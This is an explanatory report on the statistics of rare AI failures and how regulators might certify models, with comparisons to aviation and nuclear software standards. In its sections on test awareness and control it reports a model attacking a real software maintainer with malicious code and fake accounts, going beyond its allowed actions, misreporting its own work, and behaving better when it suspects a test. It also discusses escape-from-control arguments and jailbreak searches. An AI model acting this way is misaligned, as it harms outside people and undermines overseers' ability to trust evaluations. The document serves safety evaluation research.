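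Their estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to decide whether a model with an estimate of one in 30 million meets a limit of one in 10 million.

### Splitting an answer while the model writes it

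In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to half-written answers, so they don't need an altered model. They start many answers to the same request and pause them at set points. At each pause, they group the answers by how likely each seems to turn out badly and divide the computing budget equally among the groups.

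Suppose there are 100 answers, each with a starting weight of 0.01. If five look worrying at the first pause, the worrying group has a total weight of 0.05 and the harmless group 0.95. The researchers then continue with 50 answers from each group, copying some and dropping others. Each worrying answer now has a weight of 0.001, and each harmless one 0.019. When all the answers are finished, the estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the harmful ones.

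Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, so a poor grouping only makes it less precise. If a regulator revises the definition of a failure, a tester can also reuse the same answers, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may cover the new one badly. However, the best signals for grouping come from the model's internal activity, and answers that look harmless until their last sentence will mostly end up in the group that gets less attention than it needs.

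### Testing through the public interface

An outside tester of a commercial model can usually only send prompts and read the replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that splitting can work with only this access. They looked for runaway answers, in which a model keeps writing or reasoning far beyond any sensible length. Length is a convenient score because a tester can see that a 5,000-token answer is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token answer is.

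Splitting also needs a way to vary a prompt slightly. The researchers generated each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed recipe turned into a string of 40 tokens, so a small change in the numbers gave a related prompt. They began with 1,000 prompts and at each step kept the tenth that produced the longest answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the length threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. In the best case, where the copies are independent, plain sampling would have needed roughly 100,000 prompts for the same precision. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1.3 percent.

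These probabilities apply to random strings of tokens, which people rarely type into a chatbot. The vocabulary of a small helper model determined which strings were likely, and switching to another helper changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled measurements for comparing models, not estimates of what happens in real use. The four results they checked against plain sampling agreed well with it, but they don't claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

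A regulator could use this method for costs, length or anything else that varies by degree. A forbidden action, which the model either takes or doesn't, would first need a graded score.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Importance sampling over answers estimates the chance of failure for a fixed request. But deployment brings new requests, and a few may be far more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of these requests will be.

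One way to estimate rare failures with fewer samples starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's sampled answer to a fixed query shows a given behaviour. This probability is usually above zero even for queries that have produced only refusals so far. A small test is therefore more informative if it measures these probabilities. If 1,000 queries all produce refusals, their elicitation probabilities still show how likely each one is to produce the behaviour.

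The next step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. The researchers assume that, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, gives some reason to expect this. It shows that the largest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this form. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n queries, the worst one should be at about the level that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives −ln n = aψ + b, so the forecast is

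ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

which converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by a constant, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so the constant is two thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
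|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only refusals in a test of 1,000 queries would get a useful warning from this table.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries meant to draw out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful answer. They compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data, not just the tail.

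| Result | Straight-line tail fit | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any harmful answer, in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit came within one order of magnitude of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining forecasts missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts are usually decent but occasionally useless, and Jones and colleagues don't give an uncertainty range that would help a reader identify the bad ones.

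A third of the bounds were too low, which is a lot for a regulator, since a 95 percent confidence bound should be too low at most 5 percent of the time.

The chance of at least one harmful answer can also be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63 percent. The researchers therefore forecast the combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

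The weak point is the straight line, which is fitted to ten queries and describes only the kinds of query in the test. If one query in a million contains a hidden trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of including one, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores can't reveal that the trigger exists. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same mix of queries, although users and attackers change what they ask. The largest deployments in their experiments had 500,000 queries. A service with a billion queries a day needs a much longer extrapolation, which nobody can check against actual results beforehand.

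### Bounds, estimates and access

Of these methods, only plain sampling gives an upper bound on the failure rate without assumptions about failures nobody has seen, though the conditions behind the rule of three still apply.

| Method | What it assumes about failures | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Nothing beyond the test conditions | Ordinary use | Upper bound |
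| Importance sampling over answers | The proposal produces every important kind of failure often enough | The model's weights, in the versions tested so far | Estimate |
| Splitting over prompts | A score shows which prompts are close to causing failure | Ordinary use | Estimate |
| Splitting during an answer | Half-written answers show signs of what is coming | Control over generation, and usually the model's internal activity | Estimate |
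| Activation extrapolation | Internal activity follows the fitted pattern far into the tail | The model's internal activity | Estimate |
| Straight-line tail forecast | The most dangerous queries continue the trend of the ten worst in the test | The probabilities the model gives to set answers, or many samples per query | Forecast |

Government evaluators inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, could have the internal access that most of these methods need. They should also build the proposal distribution themselves, or have a second team build another one independently, because a developer who builds it knows which failures it covers and has little reason to look for others.

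None of these experiments involved an agent working on a long task. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before replying, though they explain how to extend their formula to conversations by simulating the user. Yang and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens at a time. For an agent that works for a day, the weights multiply over far more tokens, and a simulator has to replace every website and program the agent uses. The savings would matter most for such agents, because each run costs perhaps $100, but no one has yet shown how much of the savings would remain.

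## Why results from tests may not hold in use

All of these methods give a failure rate under test conditions. In use, the mix of situations may be different, some people will try to make the system fail, and a model may behave differently because nothing suggests that anyone is testing it. The judge may also have miscounted the failures during the test.

### When a rare situation becomes common

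Suppose a robotaxi meets a flooded road on one trip in 1,000. It fails on one in 100 of those trips and on one in 100,000 of all the others. Its overall failure rate per trip is

0.999 × 1/100,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 = about 1 in 50,000

In an unusually wet year, floods become ten times as common, and the rate becomes

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 = about 1 in 9,100

The same car fails 5.5 times as often when floods are ten times as common. If a rare situation accounts for a share φ of all failures, making it ten times as common multiplies the failure rate by about 1 + 9φ. Floods account for half of this car's failures, so φ is 0.5. If they accounted for a tenth, the failure rate would nearly double, and if they accounted for all failures, it would rise tenfold.

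An inspector usually doesn't know φ, because a test of 50,000 trips would produce about one failure, too few to show what share of failures happen in floods. Whatever φ is, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold if no situation becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test. To guarantee a rate of one in 10,000 through any change of that size, the test has to support a rate of one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trips without a failure instead of 30,000. An inspector who is worried only about floods can instead show a rate below one in 200 on flooded roads and below one in 20,000 elsewhere, which takes about 75,000 trips, some 740 of them on flooded roads.

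Neither approach covers situations that never came up in the test. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes programs with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a certain combination of inputs and in which they routinely fail at their normal job. The supplier's operating records usually contain no examples of this mode, so a customer whose inputs match the recorded mix in every respect but one may still see failures that the records gave no reason to expect. In another of Ladkin's cases, the developers of a moderately critical program assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

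Ladkin is even more doubtful about operating systems, for which everything from start-up to shutdown counts as a single input. Such a sequence will almost never recur, and Ladkin can't see how anyone could show that future inputs will be the same as past ones. An agent's day-long task has the same problem. Requiring inputs to recur seems too strict, because a sample supports a bound as long as future inputs come from the same mix. But it is hard to show that two sets of day-long tasks come from the same mix when no two tasks are alike.

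The mix of driving conditions changes from city to city. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study, Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers overall but more in Austin. The Austin result may be partly due to chance or to the problems of a new service. Still, anyone who had used the overall figure to forecast Austin's would have wrongly expected Waymo's cars to have fewer crashes there than human drivers.

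### When people look for failures

Ladkin notes that a malicious insider who knows how to switch on the maintenance mode could keep the program out of action almost continuously, however rarely the combination of inputs occurs by accident.

An average failure rate doesn't measure the risk from people who are trying to get harmful answers, because they choose their inputs. One rewording of a request that Angell and colleagues tried raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from almost nothing to 1.5 in 1,000. Anyone who found that wording and sent it 2,000 times would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The amount of harm then depends on how many people look for such wordings and what they want, and hardly at all on how many ordinary queries the service answers.

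A better measure is the effort it takes to find a failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. According to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

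A law could specify how many hours of expert effort it should take to find a jailbreak, but this measure is harder to interpret than a failure rate. The result depends on who the experts are and what tools they have, and an attacker can now hand much of the search to AI agents. The measure also covers only the first discovery. If somebody posts a jailbreak online, the next user needs no skill to use it, so how quickly the developer can block it matters just as much.

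A search for failures that finds none doesn't support a bound on them, because another team may think of a test that this one didn't. But a search can prove that a failure exists, even one that ordinary queries would almost never reveal, such as a hidden trigger.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose an agent does something forbidden once in a million runs. The judge catches every real case but also wrongly flags one good run in 1,000. In a million runs, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and flag one real failure. If p is the true failure rate, c the share of failures the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged run is a real failure is

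pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

which here is about one in 1,000.

An inspector can therefore learn almost nothing about the failure rate by counting the runs the judge flags. The number of false alarms in a million runs typically varies by about 32 from one test to the next, so a single real failure would not be noticeable in the count. For the real failures to number twice the typical variation, the test would need about four billion runs. The inspector would also have to know the judge's false-alarm rate to well within a tenth of a percent of its value.

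Somebody has to check the flags. At ten minutes each, 1,001 flags would take one person about 167 hours, or four weeks of work, which is manageable. A second model could do the first round of checking, but two language models may make the same mistakes, and the second would then remove fewer false alarms than its own error rate suggests.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four because it left out some transcripts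 in which the model also had internet access, including those from the fourth incident.

Reducing false alarms often means missing more real failures. AISI revised an AI judge several times to reduce its false alarms about cheating. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the judge may still miss some cases. Ladkin points out that one failure can also hide another. If a simulated car's software crashes just before the car would have hit someone, the log may record only the software crash.

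Human checkers make mistakes too. The blogger peralice (2026) reread some runs in which a grader had marked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating, and at first thought the marks were false alarms because the model's account of its work was so convincing. On closer inspection, peralice found that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

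### When the model recognises a test

A model has test awareness when it detects that it is probably being evaluated. This can make its behaviour better or worse, depending on what kind of test it infers.

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the hacking safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model described the maintainer as a persona in the exercise. A person rejected the code,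 and AISI said the setup didn't reflect commercial use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, published by AISI in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code, with another model simulating the internet. They edited the notes the model relied on for its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually said attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

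An inspector who relied on interviewing the model would therefore have reached the wrong verdict. The replays also show why a model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse its actions. Mythos 5 formed that belief on poor evidence, such as a file that many programmers keep for their AI assistants, and acted on it against a real person.

To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

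| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short, when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
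| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the job is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but it and the other recent Anthropic models raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as people intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models would behave better in real use or are just better at spotting this kind of test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

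GPT-6 Astra's result may instead make it look riskier than it would be in use. In 89 percent of runs, it correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated. A model that treats its environment as fake may take risks that it would avoid on the real internet.

Results also depend on how the test is designed. eWeek reports that Anthropic's simulations produced severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.3 percent in AISI's exercises. The two tests counted different actions in different scenarios, so they don't contradict each other, but an inspector who saw only one would judge the model very differently from an inspector who saw only the other.

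### The results for Mythos 5.2

In one of Anthropic's audits before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that test awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. This method can detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words, which Anthropic had already found in Mythos 5.

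AISI also tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and published results in December. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The same report mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Neither percentage shows how the model behaves in use. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and one that does suspect a test may still act as it would have otherwise. cheema complains that Anthropic published hardly any estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic nevertheless rated the model's risk of harmful misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation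 that test awareness might be more common than the company believed.

To measure the effect, a tester can change the model's beliefs while keeping the task the same. peralice did this with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In a task designed to elicit cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 percent.

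This is direct evidence that one model behaves better when told it is being tested. It comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice, who deliberately picked the change most likely to have an effect, calls it very tentative. A model may also respond differently to being told it is being tested than to inferring that it might be.

A rough calculation shows how much such an effect could matter. Suppose a model cheats in 7 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 34 percent when it doesn't. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and 1 percent of real tasks. (OpenAI has reported that its models mistook 0.76 percent of the company's internal work for a simulation, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.) The model would then cheat in 8 percent of test runs and 34 percent of real tasks.

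A model's ability to suspect a test weakens the evidence from a clean record even more. By the rule of three, 300 runs without an attack support an upper bound of 1 percent on the attack rate. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96 percent of runs, only about 12 of the 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper bound on the attack rate in such runs is 22 percent.

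### Dangerous tests and uninformative ones

Some researchers think this problem can't be solved for sufficiently capable agents. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in Science in 2024, that testing such agents is likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose their actions to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. One can set out the argument in five steps:

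1. An agent of this kind may have a reason to escape human control, because people could switch it off or change its reward.
2. A capable agent would act on that reason only when it had a good chance of success. Until then, behaving well serves it better.
3. To find out what the agent would do with such a chance, a tester has to offer it one, either real or fake.
4. If the chance is real, the agent may take it, and the test itself causes the disaster.
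5. If the chance is fake, a capable enough agent may notice and behave well, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do with a real one.

They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. The ban they propose would not depend on a test of behaviour.

AISI has experienced a mild version of the fourth step. It gave agents internet access because real attackers would have it, and some agents used that access against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet controls and could monitor the tests as they ran. The harm that Cohen and colleagues have in mind would be far worse, and nobody could respond to it by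 pausing the tests.

The argument depends most on the fifth step. A fake chance to misbehave is informative if the agent can't tell that it is fake, and Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its exercises were tests of alignment. The later models suspected this far more often, so fake chances were already becoming less informative within a few months. The first step has less support. Mythos 5 apparently attacked the maintainer to finish its exercise, and nothing in the investigation suggests that it was trying to escape control. But testers face the same difficulty with any agent that behaves better when it suspects a test, whatever its reason.

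A test result is uninformative only when the model passes. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of exercises, which was good evidence against it even though the exercises were simulated. A regulator could refuse to approve a model because of such a result. Under this argument, though, it could not use a pass as grounds for approving a highly capable planner.

### Does regulation before release need a causal theory?

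In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim that applies to every deep-learning system, whether or not it can plan or recognise tests. They start from crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds because, by the laws of motion, the forces will be smaller. Biological theory similarly guides the choice of which patients to include in drug trials. In both cases, regulators have a causal theory that connects the test to situations they haven't tested.

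Some researchers argue that no theory yet shows when a deep learning system's test results will hold in use, because nobody knows which features of an input a network relies on. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on six requests, half of them dangerous. Every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones does. A toy that had learned to refuse only requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child left the word out. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour, so regulators can't assure safety before release.

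That conclusion is too strong, because the regulator can use test results to predict how a policy will handle more inputs from the same mix without a causal theory. It needs a causal theory to predict how the policy will handle inputs unlike those tested. If the regulator tests the toy on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those children actually make, and the toy handles them all safely, its failure rate on such requests is probably below one in 1,000, whatever rule it has learned. The six requests in the example mislead the regulator because there are too few of them and somebody made them up.

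Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that developers change their models until they pass, so the models come to fit quirks of the benchmark, even when the test set is hidden. This does happen when developers can try repeatedly, but a regulator can prevent most of it by drawing new requests for each attempt and counting the attempts. The claim that test results may not hold in use is much more persuasive when the kinds of requests people make change. If children start asking the toy about something new, the 3,000 old requests are little help in predicting its answers, and there is no equivalent of the laws of motion to use instead.

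Their proposal has two tiers. A person would have to oversee every decision where a malfunction would be too grave, as with medical devices or border control, however well the system had done in tests. Other products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. They recognise that the overseer may end up approving everything. Someone who has seen 10,000 correct decisions in a row is unlikely to check the next one carefully.

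### Narrower use, realistic tests and monitoring

A regulator can limit a system's approval to the conditions in which it was tested, which keeps the mix of situations in use close to the mix in the test. For example, the robotaxi company could stop its cars from taking flooded roads. If the cars recognise and refuse 95 percent of flooded trips in the wet year, the failure rate on the remaining trips falls from one in 9,100 to about one in 66,000, which is lower than the rate before floods became more common.

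An operator can't easily restrict what a text-reading agent takes in, but can restrict what it is able to do. Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without internet access. Such limits work even if the model recognises tests or people search for ways to make it fail, provided the limits can't be bypassed. But they also make the agent less useful, since without internet access it can't do many of the jobs customers want.

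Tests built from real usage are closer to the conditions of use. Williams and colleagues had an unreleased model continue real ChatGPT conversations, so the mix of topics came from actual users and the prompts contained no invented scenario that the model could recognize as a test. This helps with both test awareness and differences in the mix of topics between testing and use. But the conversations were with an older model, and a more capable one will attract new kinds of work and new attackers. Agents are also harder to test realistically, because a simulated internet may reveal that they are being tested, and using the real internet exposes strangers to their actions.

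Monitoring after a full or staged release avoids both problems because it observes the system with its real users. It is the only one of the three methods that can directly measure the failure rate in use. But the monitor has to judge which outputs are failures, and it sometimes judges wrongly. On a service with a billion queries a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 means a million false alarms daily, too many for any company to check by hand.

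It is also unclear how well monitoring will work on future models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen can prevent some of the harm, but one that reviews logs afterwards can only help to prevent the next failure. Reviewing logs is good enough for errors such as wrong refunds, but not where a single failure would be catastrophic.

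## How safety-critical industries certify software they cannot measure

Airliners have used software to move their control surfaces since the 1980s. Regulators approve this software even though nobody has tested it for long enough to show that it meets the required failure rate. Aviation, nuclear power and the process industries have found several ways to decide whether to approve software without measuring its failure rate, and some of them might work for learned policies.

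### Aviation's target and its software levels

For an airliner, each kind of catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, should happen less than about once per billion flight hours. The number comes from a rough calculation in regulators' guidance. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about one in ten of them, so regulators allowed one per 10 million hours from all systems combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them.

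Engineers check hardware against this target by combining the failure rates of its parts. For software, they assign a level instead of a failure rate. The level depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed, and it determines how many objectives the developers have to meet. DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

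| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the system, per flight hour | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | 26 |
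| E | None | None | 0 |

Nothing in the standard shows that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails once in a billion hours, or that meeting 62 produces software that fails once in 100,000.

One group of objectives covers how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose the software should raise the spoilers, the panels that help a landing aircraft stay on the ground, only when sensors show weight on both the left and right wheels, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and".

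- At level C, the tests have to run every statement. A single test with weight on both sides does that, and the faulty program passes it.
- At level B, the condition also has to come out both true and false. A second test, with no weight on either side, achieves this, and the program passes again.
- At level A, the tests have to show that each sensor can change the result by itself. That requires tests with weight on one side only, and the program fails them because it raises the spoilers.

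The stricter objective catches a real mistake that the looser ones miss. It still doesn't tell anyone how often the finished software will fail.

### Operating history under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down chemical plants. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. The ranges apply to a whole safety function, including its hardware, and developers of the software mostly follow lists of recommended practices. But the standard gives statistics a larger role than DO-178C does. One annex, which is guidance and not a requirement, lists how much failure-free history would qualify existing software for each level. At 95 percent confidence, the amounts are:

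| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million |
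| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |

These amounts are the rule of three applied to the strict end of each range. Ladkin applies it to the loose end, which requires only a tenth as much history. The difference can decide a case, such as when a supplier has logs of 100 million failure-free hours and wants to use the software at SIL 3. That is more than three times what Ladkin requires but only a third of what the annex lists. The supplier could fairly object to the annex, because Ladkin's amount is enough to show that the software belongs somewhere in the range.

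Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach. The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same every time. They argue that this is rarely true of software, because its stored data and surroundings keep changing. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

This example is weaker than it looks for a single copy. The clean record supports an upper bound of about one failure per 11,700 hours, which is correct because the program really fails about once in 35,000 hours. But the bound becomes wrong when someone adds up the hours from many copies. A thousand copies would collect 35 million clean hours, enough for SIL 2 under the annex, and then all fail on the same day, though their true failure rate is too high even for SIL 1. Copies of a language model also share faults,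 so running 1,000 of them for a day can't reveal a fault that appears only on another date or after a news event changes what everybody asks.

The objection about stored data has a partial answer. Ladkin notes that some reactor protection systems return to a fixed starting state after each demand, which makes the demands independent, as the mathematics requires. Daniels and Tudor allow a similar exception for simple interlocks that store no data.

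### Nuclear claim limits and a different second system

Nuclear regulators accept failure probabilities for software but limit how low a probability an operator can claim. They are generally wary of claims below about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system. Reactors often need a lower failure probability than that. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system at Sizewell B needed a failure probability of one in 10 million, and that a later British reactor design called for one in a billion.

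The test of 46,000 demands at Sizewell B was large enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands. The remaining factor of 1,000 usually comes from adding a second shutdown system that works differently, and Sizewell B's second system uses no software. If that system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the two systems fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 10 million.

The assumption of independence is the weak part of that calculation. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same requirements and ran them all on a million inputs. Daniels and Tudor write that the programs were individually very reliable, but that more than one failed on substantially more inputs than if their failures had been independent.

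Two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. But if their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on one hard input in 100. That is one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times more often.

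The second program still helps in this example, since the pair fails together a tenth as often as a single program does. A later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data found a similar benefit. A majority vote among three programs reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average, compared with using one. That reduction is useful but far short of the factor of 1,000 that Sizewell B needed. Using separate teams also can't protect against a mistake in the requirements they were all given.

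Regulators disagree about how much to rely on this kind of diversity. Daniels and Tudor describe a meeting at which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), citing a draft document it had never formally issued, said that careful development alone would not be enough to guard against a total loss of flight controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a different view.

Networks have the same difficulty with hard inputs. One experimental design for reading airport signs uses two dissimilar networks to meet the requirements for level C. If both were trained on few photographs of signs half covered in snow, they may well misread the same signs.

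### Making the second system simple

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around part of the problem. They considered a system in which a complex channel does the normal work, and a very simple one only has to bring the system to a safe state when the complex one fails dangerously. Assessors estimate how often the complex channel fails and the probability that the simple channel contains any fault at all. The chance that both channels fail on a demand is then at most the product of these two estimates. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains the argument.

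Multiplying the probabilities is safe here because whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the input is. The calculation also pessimistically assumes that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

What remains is anything that could defeat both channels at once, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. If C is the probability of such a common cause, P_A the failure probability of the complex channel, and P_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

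P(system fails) = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

According to the same account, the British nuclear industry doesn't allow claims of C below one in 100,000. The account gives this limit per operating hour but uses it as a probability per demand. With C at that limit and P_A and P_B both at one in 1,000, the result is 1.1 in 100,000. About nine tenths of that comes from C, so making the complex channel ten times more reliable would reduce the total by only about 8 percent.

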